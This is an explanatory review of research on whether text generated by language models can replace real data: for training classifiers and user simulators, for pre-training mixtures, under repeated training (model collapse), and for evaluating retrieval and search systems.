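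An experiment on chatbots gives more direct evidence that realistic user behaviour matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants trained with different simulated users, then tested them on 1,024 real conversations from WildChat. The assistant whose simulated user had learned from real messages improved most in clarity, level of detail and cultural sensitivity. An assistant trained with a model that merely played the role of a user improved significantly only in clarity. More realistic simulated users did not significantly improve numerical accuracy or the correctness of code, which depend more on problem-solving ability than on how the assistant deals with people.

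## Experiments that train on generated data and test on real data

Statistical comparisons can show that generated messages are too long or too polite, but not how much this harms a system trained on them. The "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" check measures that harm by training one copy of a system on generated data and another on real data, then testing both on real data. Results have been mixed. Predictors trained on generated hip-fracture records did much worse than one trained on real records, whereas ERMI, a small network trained on tasks generated by Claude 2, did well on real prediction problems.

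Factors other than realism can decide the result. A developer can often afford many more generated examples than real ones, and the larger number can partly make up for lower quality. In a real dataset, people read an existing message and decide whether it is sarcastic, whereas a developer who generates data usually picks the label first and asks for a message to fit it, so borderline messages are probably rarer in generated data. The model that writes the examples may also have more knowledge than the people who labelled the real data, and a small classifier can improve by learning some of it, even if the messages are unrealistic. Real training data have the advantage of usually coming from the same collection and annotators as the test data.

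### Classifying texts

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared real and generated training sets of the same size. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, write 3,000 texts for every label in ten tasks. One version of the prompt contained no real texts, and the other contained a few, drawn from a tenth of the real training data. They trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on each set and tested it on real texts. To rank the tasks by subjectivity, they asked 54 crowd workers to choose the more objective task from pairs. The table gives BERT's accuracy on six of the ten tasks, from the most objective to the most subjective.

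| Task | Real training data | Generated without real examples | Generated with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Spam text messages | 98.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Emotions on Reddit | 94.6% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| Irony in tweets | 73.9% | 63.6% | 81.9% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 90.3% | 51.2% | 64.8% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 61.7% | 87.0% |

When the prompt contained no real examples, models trained on the generated data were 4 to 6 points less accurate than models trained on real data on the four most objective tasks, and 10 to 39 points less accurate on the other six. Including real examples reduced the average gap across all ten tasks from 16.7 points to 7.9. Li and colleagues note that the generated texts were less diverse than the real ones, especially for the subjective tasks, and suggest that GPT-3.5 could not cover the full range of human humour or sarcasm.

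The humour result may have another cause. Crowd workers who labelled a sample of these texts agreed only slightly more often than chance, yet the classifier trained on real data was right 97% of the time. It must have relied on something other than what the workers found funny, perhaps differences in style between the texts' sources. GPT-3.5 had no information about such differences unless it was given examples, and training on texts generated with examples recovered most of the lost accuracy. The gap on subjective tasks may therefore partly reflect how closely generated texts match the peculiarities of one dataset.

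Irony is the exception in the table. Training on tweets generated using real examples beat training on real tweets by 8 points. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are suited to writing ironic tweets because these are a form of creative writing with few formal rules. Cleaner labels in the generated data could also explain the difference.

Training on text from newer generators still gives worse results than training on human text, at least when the generators are small. Lago and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to write reviews with five levels of sentiment. A classifier trained on human reviews was right 58% of the time, compared with 38% to 43% for classifiers trained on generated reviews and about 20% for guessing. On reviews from Yelp, which supplied none of the training data, the figures were 57% and 38% to 44%, so a shared source for training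 and test reviews explains little of the advantage of human data.

Training on human data gave 93% accuracy in labelling parts of speech, compared with 72% to 82% for generated data. For marking which word depends on which, the scores were 93% and at most 25%. Poor labels mainly explain this last score. The language models often produced impossible sentence structures, which the researchers had to repair, so the classifier would have learned the wrong analysis even if the sentences had been perfectly natural.

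The same experiment suggests that easy reviews, when written by people, still contain a lot that helps a classifier label harder ones. Lago and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the third of each dataset that it had labelled with the most confidence. Accuracy barely fell with human reviews, to 56.5%, but ranged from 18% to 39% with generated ones. The lowest of these scores may come from failed training runs, because training on a random third of one model's reviews also gave 18%. Even the highest, however, was far below the result for human reviews.

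### More variety and a higher loss

If generated data fail because they are repetitive, more varied data should do better. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested this on two tasks: answering questions about long stories and completing five-sentence stories. For each task, they generated seven datasets of increasing variety, measured by dividing the number of different five-word sequences by the total number. They made each dataset the same size as the real one and fine-tuned language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters.

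Variety generally helped, but every model trained on generated data had a higher loss on real test data than its counterpart trained on real data. This was true even for stories, where the generated data were more varied than the real data. The KL divergence between real and generated data was 0.006 to 0.011 for the questions but 2.5 to 3.0 for the stories, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results on stories to this difference. The generated stories may have varied in ways the real ones don't, because the prompt asked for engaging stories on topics such as war, revenge and redemption, while the real stories are mostly about everyday events.

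A lower divergence did not always mean better training data. Among the generated story datasets, the more varied ones tended to be further from the real stories but still trained better models. The divergence also did not reflect a large gap in coverage of the real questions. It was close to zero for the questions, but a plot of text embeddings showed that even the most varied generated dataset covered only a small part of their range.

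Some of the disadvantage of generated text comes from scoring models by their loss on real text. That loss is lowest for a model that has learned the distribution of real text, p. It is higher by KL(p‖q) for a model that has perfectly learned the distribution of generated text, q. With unlimited training data, a model trained on generated text can therefore at best match one trained on real text. It can do better only if real examples are so scarce that a model trained on them ends up further from p than q is.

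Experiments that mixed real and generated data fit this reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues held the size of the dataset fixed, replacing just 10% of the real examples with generated ones raised the loss. When they added generated questions to only 2,204 real ones, the loss fell, although one model got worse again once about 80% of the questions were generated. Adding generated stories to 2,000 real ones gradually made the results worse, as one would expect from the much larger divergence. When models were trained on generated questions alone, larger datasets led to a higher loss on the real test, presumably because the models learned the wrong distribution more thoroughly.

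### Learning to write what people write

A news classifier only uses text to learn the topic, but a model that simulates people has matching the text as its whole task. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending about a month trying to train such a model on generated data for HumanLM, a Stanford project, before switching to real data.

They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several replies to a post and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward was the similarity between the embeddings of the model's reply and the reply in the dataset. The reward rose steadily with 10,000 generated replies. It barely changed with about 10,000 real replies and the same method and computing power, so a developer who looked only at the generated data would have thought the method worked.

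To explain the difference, Wu and Khatua measured how probable each reply was under Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either dataset. Replies by GPT-4o-mini had about the same high average log-probability per token as Qwen's own, even though the two models come from different companies. Human replies were less probable and spread over a much wider range. For example, when a Reddit post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, the generated replies agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons, while many people just mocked the post. Wu and Khatua conclude that training on generated replies mostly reinforces the kind of replies language models already produce.

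The flat reward is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward compares each reply with what one particular person wrote. A model therefore scores higher by always giving the most common kind of reply than by reproducing the real mix. If 50% of people agree with a post, 30% disagree and 20% mock it, a perfect simulator would match a given person's kind of reply 38% of the time, and a model that always agreed would match 50%. If generated replies all agreed, a model could match 100% of them. The variety in real replies thus limits the reward any method can reach. Wu and Khatua expect the model trained on generated replies to fail on real ones, but the reward curves do not test this directly, because they track each model's reward on its own kind of data.

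Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found the same pattern when they measured how predictable texts are to a model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which equals 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty. Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on other small models' answers and 7.0 on people's answers to the same questions.

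They then tested whether using several source models makes generated data a better substitute for human writing. They fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers from people, from one Llama model or from four models by different developers. Both sizes had lower perplexity on held-out human answers after training on four sources than after training on one. Their perplexity was also lower than that of the original models, so training on the mixed data had made them better at predicting human writing.

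It is unclear how much of this comes from the number of sources. The single source was always a Llama model, and the 8-billion-parameter model learned from answers by a copy of itself, which it could already predict almost perfectly. A single source from another developer might also have helped. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of diversity from the effects of other differences between the models, such as how each developer tuned them.

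Human answers had a clearer effect on how the models judged other texts. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Llama model strongly preferred generated news summaries to human ones, with an average gap of 0.56 between preference scores that run from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.37 after training on one source, 0.31 after training on four, and almost exactly zero after training on human answers. The larger model's gap fell only from 0.62 to 0.50, even after training on human answers.

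All the kinds of fine-tuning could make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the replies tended to be rated lower in quality after training on human answers. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which had the preference gap of 0.62, rated the replies, so some of the apparent loss of quality may just reflect its preference for generated text.

### Safety probes that transfer to real conversations

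Generated conversations have worked well for training probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations as input. The model already computes these activations when it processes a conversation, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B to flag conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

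GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on a few telltale words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in four languages and various lengths and tones. They also removed examples that a classifier could sort by such words alone. They tested the probes on six other datasets, five of which contained text from real settings, such as medical notes and conversations with chatbots. The average AUROC was above 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Language models of about 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well but used roughly a million times as much computation.

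The test was somewhat easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training examples and the test conversations, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. However, people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. The researchers also removed ambiguous conversations and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes.

The share of high-stakes conversations in the data strongly affects how often an alarm is correct. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. In a balanced test, about 98% of the probe's alarms would be correct. If only 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so only about 30% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore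 recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

The probes also gave most conversations too low a probability of being high-stakes. AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. The training examples may partly explain the low probabilities. In one of them, someone complains about negligence at a construction site that "endangers us all". A probe trained on such dramatic messages could well give too low a probability to a calm description of a real danger. The probes still relied somewhat on telltale words. The best probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped doing so when the researchers deleted "emergency".

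In this experiment, the probes gained most of their skill from generated data, and real conversations adapted them to the setting where they would be used. Adding just 32 real conversations to the training data noticeably raised the probes' average AUROC, and adding more raised it above the best language model's. Probes trained on both kinds of data also beat those trained on real conversations alone, even when 256 real conversations were available.

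### Generated histories that beat real ones

Realism can even be a disadvantage when real data record something other than what the model needs to learn. For *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta generated histories of items that shoppers might look at on an online marketplace. They trained four standard recommendation systems on either generated or real histories, then tested them on real ones. They measured recall at 100, which is how often the items that users chose next were among a system's top 100 suggestions. Recall for one system, SASRec, was 2.3 times as high after training on generated histories as after training on real ones. The other three systems also did better with generated histories, whether they made 10, 100 or 1,000 suggestions.

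The researchers think this happened because real histories reflect what the site showed people as well as what they wanted. Shoppers click more on items at the top of a page and never click on items they don't see. The generated histories have no page positions and spread attention more evenly over items. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality in how often each item appears, was about 0.64 for generated histories and over 0.95 for real ones. The generated histories are a less realistic record of behaviour, but they may represent people's tastes better.

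This result is little evidence of whether data from a language model can replace real data, because no language model generated the histories. The researchers used real histories to find items that tended to attract the same users, linked those items in a network, and produced each new history by a random walk along the links. Every generated history therefore draws on the combined behaviour of many real users.

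The comparison may also have put the real histories at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed every item from them that did not appear in the generated ones. This filtering could have left gaps in the sequences and made them harder to learn from, which may explain some of the very large difference. Systems trained on real histories should otherwise have had an advantage, since the real test histories came from the same site and contained the same distortions.

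### How much generated text to use in pre-training

Developers of language models can train on web text and generated text together, so they need to know what proportion of generated text works best. Two papers that use the same method give some of the few direct estimates. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) compares models trained on a trillion tokens, of which none, 125 billion or 250 billion were generated. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the best amount was 125 billion, or about 12.5% of the total. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best amount for a model with 6 billion parameters was 250 billion, or about 25%.

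The second paper's conclusion that the best share grows with model size is plausible but rests on two models and three settings. The largest amount tested was 250 billion, so the larger model might have done better with more.

The best share of generated text also depends on the measure used. In smaller runs, most question-answering scores peaked at around 75 billion generated tokens, but perplexity on two text collections kept falling as the amount increased. These results are compatible with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that replacing real examples raises the loss, because the supply of real text in these pre-training runs was limited and the alternative to generated text was to repeat the same real text. A model learns less from each repetition, and too many can do harm. When Zhang and colleagues at Meta trained language models on a small set of shopping histories, the loss on unseen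 histories began to rise after about 16 repeats.

Both pre-training papers contrast their results with distillation, in which a model learns from the output of another model, usually a stronger one. Distillation studies typically find that training on generated text alone is more efficient. The best share of generated text can range from an eighth to all of the training text, depending on how much a model can learn from it that it can't learn from the real text in the dataset, so a good result from a strong generator isn't evidence that its text is realistic.

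The type of generated text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewritten web pages with textbook-style text, each at 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% of the training data. According to Lago and colleagues, the paper found that mixing rewritten and original text can speed up training, and that the best mixture depends on a trade-off between variety in wording and variety in meaning.

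The proportions of synthetic data reported in different studies are not always comparable. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the training data called synthetic includes the original documents as well as their rewrites. The originals average 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708. With four rewrites per document, about 70% of the tokens in this data are generated, so a mixture described as half synthetic would contain about 35% generated text.

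### When realism matters

Whether unrealistic data do harm depends partly on whether anyone can correct the error afterwards. Wrong base rates are often easy to correct. Suppose a developer trains a fraud classifier on equal numbers of generated fraudulent and honest messages, but only 1% of real messages are fraudulent. If g is the share of fraud in the training data and r the real share, the corrected odds of fraud are

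classifier's odds × [r/(1 − r)] / [g/(1 − g)].

A message that the classifier rates as 90% likely to be fraudulent has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives about 0.09, or a probability of 8%. Someone who trusted the original figure would block many honest customers, but a developer who knows the real rate can correct the figure without retraining the classifier.

The correction works only if the messages within each category are realistic. If the generated fraud is cruder than real fraud, the classifier's odds will be wrong in a way that no single multiplier can fix for every message. A developer would need labelled real messages to find out how often a score of 90% is correct.

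When the generated data leaves out a kind of case, the problem is harder to notice. Suppose 10% of real fraudsters write short, ordinary messages that the model never generated, and the classifier catches 20% of them and 95% of the rest. It still catches 87.5% of all fraud, so its overall score looks good even though it misses most of this group. McKenzie and colleagues' probes may have had a weakness of this kind. Despite their high average, they did worse than almost all the language models on the mental health dataset, and the researchers do not know why.

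## What happens when models are trained on generated data repeatedly

The training experiments described so far had one round, in which a model wrote data and another system learned from it. If that second system is also a language model, it can write the data for a third, and so on. Each model then learns its predecessor's errors and adds some of its own. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and of rare cases model collapse. It differs from mode collapse, which can affect a single model without repeated training.

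### Rare cases disappear first

Suppose 0.1% of real patients have a certain disease and every dataset in the loop holds 1,000 records. The chance that the first dataset contains no such patient is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If the first dataset contains no cases of the disease, a model that copies its frequencies exactly gives the disease a probability of zero, so it cannot appear in any later dataset. Even if the first dataset contains a case, the second may not. The disease has disappeared by the second dataset in about 53% of runs and by the tenth in about 84%.

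Averaging over many runs would hide this, since the average share stays at 0.1% because the disease is about six times too common in the runs where it survives. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by a single run, since developers cannot afford to repeat the whole sequence many times.

Common categories last much longer. The loop eventually leaves only one value, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the expected number of rounds until this happens is proportional to the number of records times the entropy of the original distribution. With 1,000 records and 20% smokers, a standard approximation gives about 1,000 rounds before the data contains only smokers or only non-smokers.

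A real language model also generalises, so it may produce a disease that is missing from its latest training data. But the disease's frequency in the generated data would then be a guess.

### The spread shrinks

Suppose each model fits a normal distribution to n values of a quantity such as age by maximum likelihood, then draws n new values for the next model to fit. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the expected variance falls to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds.

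A typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, less than this average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average variance at its original value, but a typical run still retains only about 36%. The mean also drifts, and with the corrected estimate its root-mean-square error after 100 rounds equals one original standard deviation.

All this assumes that each model samples faithfully. Sharpening changes the distribution much faster, and larger datasets do not slow it down. If non-smokers outnumber smokers by 4 to 1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds each round, so smokers almost disappear within three rounds as the odds rise to 16, 256 and then 65,536 to 1.

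### The result that made the problem known

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They proved that the variance in the normal example shrinks to zero with probability one, even with the corrected estimate. They also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

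Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on test text from 115 to 34. The researchers then had the model continue each 64-token block, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of it in every round, performance fell only slightly, though those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

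By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which selects likely continuations instead of sampling at random, so some of the narrowing may come from this decoding method.

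### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

In the main version of that experiment, each generated dataset replaced the one before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generated dataset to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table gives the loss on held-out stories (lower is better).

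| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data added | Round 4, data replaced | Round 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same model, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 (126 million parameters), temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Replacing the data with generated data made the loss rise, especially at the low temperature, while adding generated data to the existing data made it fall slightly. The fall may reflect more training, since the dataset had quadrupled by round 4. Size alone does not explain the difference between the two methods, because the small GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 when the researchers replaced the data with an equally large, fully generated dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about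 preserving the variety of human writing.

A linear regression shows why keeping old data helps. Let V be the expected squared error of a regression fitted to the real data. For d inputs and T records with noise variance σ², V = σ²d/(T − d − 1). In each round, the latest fit generates new outcomes for the same inputs, with fresh noise. A regression on those outcomes alone gives

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ,

where eₙ is a new error of expected size V. With replacement, the errors add up to nV.

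If the data accumulate, the new fit is the average of n batches. The first n − 1 batches average to wₙ₋₁, and the newest contributes wₙ₋₁ + eₙ, so

wₙ = [(n − 1)wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ + eₙ]/n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Squaring the weights gives an expected error of

V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < Vπ²/6 ≈ 1.64V.

After 100 rounds, the error is 100V with replacement and about 1.6V with accumulation. If the latest model generates the entire, growing dataset each round, the error is V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which reaches 5.2V after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit.

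A bounded error is still a modest achievement, because 100 batches of real data would have reduced it to roughly V/100. The same pattern holds for the normal distribution. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that with accumulation the expected variance levels off at

sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

of its original value, which is about 98% for n = 100. Accumulation also protects any rare patient in the original dataset, whose record never leaves the pile. It cannot bring back a disease that the original 1,000 records missed.

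### Disagreement about the word "collapse"

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Still others define collapse as vanishing variance or the loss of rare cases. As a result, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the field still has no general definition.

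For data meant to represent a population, the loss of rare cases matters most, but the reassuring results about accumulation mostly concern average error. Counting the items in each category may also miss the loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, generated records could keep the right number of patients with a rare disease but lose its usual symptoms.

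### Whether a small share does harm

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The error that more data cannot remove may still be small. If a share s of the training data is generated, a model that learns the mixture perfectly has a KL divergence from the real data of at most −log(1 − s), which is about 0.001 for s = 0.1%. A model that learns the mixture imperfectly could do worse, and individual rare values can still be far off. For example, if that 0.1% consists entirely of records of a condition that affects one person in 10,000, the condition becomes 11 times too common.

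*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites some settings in which a small share of generated data was harmful and others in which it was harmless or useful. The amount of real data explains part of the difference. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on instructions and responses, adding about 1,000 generated examples helped if there were at most 1,024 real ones. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always raised the loss.

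Real data also keep arriving, usually without a label that separates them from generated data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this situation for normal distributions. Each new batch mixes real values with values from the current model, and all the data accumulate. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum over rounds of

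(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

grows without limit. With batches of equal size, the second factor falls roughly as 1/t in round t. Any fixed real share is then enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. A real share that itself falls as 1/t is not, because the sum of 1/t² converges.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. It is as fast as possible if less than half of each batch is generated. If the generated share α is more than half, the squared error of the mean after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−2(1 − α)). With 90% generated data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds, instead of twice as many.

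The proof also assumes that the model samples faithfully from what it has learned. If each dataset is instead half real and half generated at a temperature of 0.5, the share of smokers stabilizes near 11%, although the true share is 20%.

### When computation is fixed

With accumulation, each model takes more compute to train than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a version in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. In five settings, including language model pre-training and fine-tuning, the loss on real data was lower than with replacement but higher than with full accumulation, and it usually levelled off.

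If every batch is the same size and only the first is real, a tenth of the accumulated data is real after ten rounds. Any particular rare record then has a one-in-ten chance of being sampled to train the next model. A case missing from one model's sample can still appear in a later one, unlike when each new batch replaces the earlier data.

Avoiding generated text is not always the best use of a fixed budget. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best share of rewritten text grows with the budget, but it covered only a single round of training.

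### Filtering and steering

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data. That conclusion can be weaker when a verifier adds information from outside the training loop. In the usual post-training procedure, as described in *Spend Wisely* (2025), a model generates examples, a verifier or reward model selects the good ones, and the model trains on those. The paper's analysis favours increasing the amount of selected data exponentially from round to round over keeping it constant.

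Filtering multiplies the ratio of one kind of answer to another by the ratio of their acceptance rates. If a checker accepts every correct solution and a fifth of the wrong ones, one round raises the ratio of correct to wrong solutions from 1.5 to 7.5. This works well for mathematics or code, but no one can tell from a single plausible patient record whether the dataset has too many smokers. A filter that prefers typical records makes the dataset less representative. If it accepts 90% of typical records and 60% of unusual ones, five rounds reduce an unusual group from 20% of the data to about 3%.

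Another approach is to steer generation toward whatever the existing data lack. The method proposed in *Gap Detection* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searches a space of text embeddings for directions that are relevant to the task but far from the nearest existing text. A language model then turns each direction into concepts, and the concepts into new examples.

One sentiment classification experiment started with 20 real examples, and every method had 100 training examples after five rounds. The Vendi Score estimates how many effectively different texts a dataset contains.

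| Method | Average similarity | Vendi Score | Accuracy on real test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the data each round | 0.362 | 9.06 | 60.0% |
| Add data without steering | 0.324 | 27.16 | 60.0% |
| Add data with steering | 0.298 | 29.20 | 62.5% |

Most of the gain in variety came from keeping the old data. The gain in accuracy amounts to one of 40 test examples. In a separate test on open-ended questions, random directions reduced similarity almost as much as the steered ones (10.3% against 10.7%), so the method's filters and prompts may account for much of the reduction. The researchers do not report retraining the generator, so they did not test whether steering prevents model collapse. Not every gap is an error, since a region may be empty because people rarely write such text.

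### Which assumptions fit actual training

Companies that pre-train large models generally add to their data rather than replace all of it in every round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and that developers keep old text and filter new text increasingly well. Full replacement is more plausible in a narrow pipeline, for example if a hospital must delete its real records under privacy rules and later generators are trained only on synthetic ones.

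The scenario in which data accumulates and some new real data is added is closer to what happens on the web, but the theory still simplifies the process. Generated text comes from many different models, most of them tuned and often sampled in ways that favour typical answers. The resulting distortions are systematic, so they do not average out as sampling noise can. People also choose which outputs to publish, and it is unclear whether their selection reduces these distortions or adds to them.

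Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases without a collapse in average performance, though they cannot say how many cases or how quickly. Turgeman and Tirer point out that generative models have kept improving. This is good evidence against a general decline but weak evidence about rare cases, which contribute little to average scores.

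## Generated data as a test of other systems

Developers also use generated data to test systems. A language model might write questions for a search engine or play a customer who wants a refund. How realistic the data must be depends on what the developer wants from the test. Someone deciding whether to launch a product needs a score that matches how often the system will succeed in real use. Someone choosing between two products only needs the right ranking. A developer who wants to improve a system needs a list of its failures, preferably with the most common ones first.

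Suppose 60% of the questions people ask a help-desk chatbot are clear and 40% are vague, but 90% of the generated test questions are clear.

| Chatbot | Correct on clear questions | Correct on vague questions | Score on real questions | Score on generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| C | 95% | 20% | 65% | 87.5% |

The generated test correctly ranks A above B, although it overstates A's score by 12 points and B's by 15. A is better than B at both clear and vague questions, so it would win on any mix of them. But C is slightly better than A on clear questions and much worse on vague ones, and the generated test wrongly ranks C first. The test also understates the share of A's failures that vague questions cause. They account for 20 of its 26 failures per 100 real questions, but only 5 of its 14 per 100 generated ones, so a developer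 who relied on the generated test would probably work on the wrong type of question.

### Questions for retrieval systems

Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer based on them. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether generated questions can rank such systems by comparing them with human questions on four datasets. Two of the datasets, SQuAD and ASQA, are public and based on Wikipedia. The other two contain questions that users asked in-house chatbots at the software company Pega. Each dataset supplied about 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 from a sample of its documents.

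The generated questions were mostly more specific and technical than the human-written ones. For example, one person asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, while GPT-4o asked which award a particular actor had won at a film festival in 2009. SQuAD was an exception because its human-written questions were already narrow and had answers of only a few words. The chatbots consistently scored higher on the generated questions.

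To compare rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four systems form six pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

When the systems differed only in how many passages the retriever could return and how relevant they had to be, the rankings mostly agreed. The average τ was 0.84 for one measure of how closely answers matched a reference answer and 0.67 for two others. When the researchers kept the retriever fixed and compared five answering models, the rankings often disagreed, and some values of τ were negative.

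The mixture of questions may matter more when comparing language models than when comparing numbers of retrieved passages, because extra passages seem to help with most kinds of question, while language models have different strengths. Van Elburg and colleagues also suspect that questions written by GPT-4o favour GPT-4o, which was one of the five models. The human questions are an imperfect standard too, because the reference answers for the two Pega datasets were written by a chatbot and edited by an expert, and so may have favoured the model behind that chatbot. Each comparison also had only four or five systems, so reversing the order of one pair changes τ a lot.

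Even in the retriever experiment, the rankings hardly agreed when they were based on how well the retriever placed relevant passages at the top, with an average τ of 0.08. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, presumably because GPT-4o had written each question from a single document. On most of the human datasets, a system limited to one passage did clearly worse. A developer who tested only on the generated questions could easily have set the passage limit too low.

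### Search queries and related models

Testing a search engine requires queries and judgments about which passages are relevant to them. A language model can supply either. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied a test collection with 51 queries from people, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older model. Human assessors and GPT-4 both judged the passages. The generated queries were longer than the real ones, and search systems tended to score higher on them.

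A regression separated the effect of the query's author from that of the judge. It used two scores between 0 and 1, NDCG and MAP. NDCG is higher when a system puts the most relevant passages near the top, while MAP only distinguishes relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

| Estimated effect | NDCG | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote the query, people judged the passages | +0.059 | +0.030 |
| GPT-4 judged the passages instead of people | +0.207 | +0.069 |
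| Additional effect of GPT-4 as judge on GPT-based systems | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |

The regression lets the judge's effect vary with query length and other characteristics, so the 0.207 is not an average over all queries. The last row is the clearest evidence of bias towards related models. Other things being equal, GPT-based systems scored 0.051 lower on MAP than traditional ones when humans judged, but only 0.019 lower when GPT-4 did.

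This advantage comes from GPT-4's judgments, not its queries. Rahmani and colleagues report that GPT-based systems also did especially well on queries by GPT-4, but they base this on scatter plots, and the regression did not test it. Eighteen queries are probably too few to show whether they did.

They conclude that bias affects absolute scores more than comparisons between systems, and most of their rankings agreed fairly well with the human ones. A bonus that every system receives cannot change a ranking, but a bonus of 0.032 for one family of models would be enough to reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

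### Simulated customers

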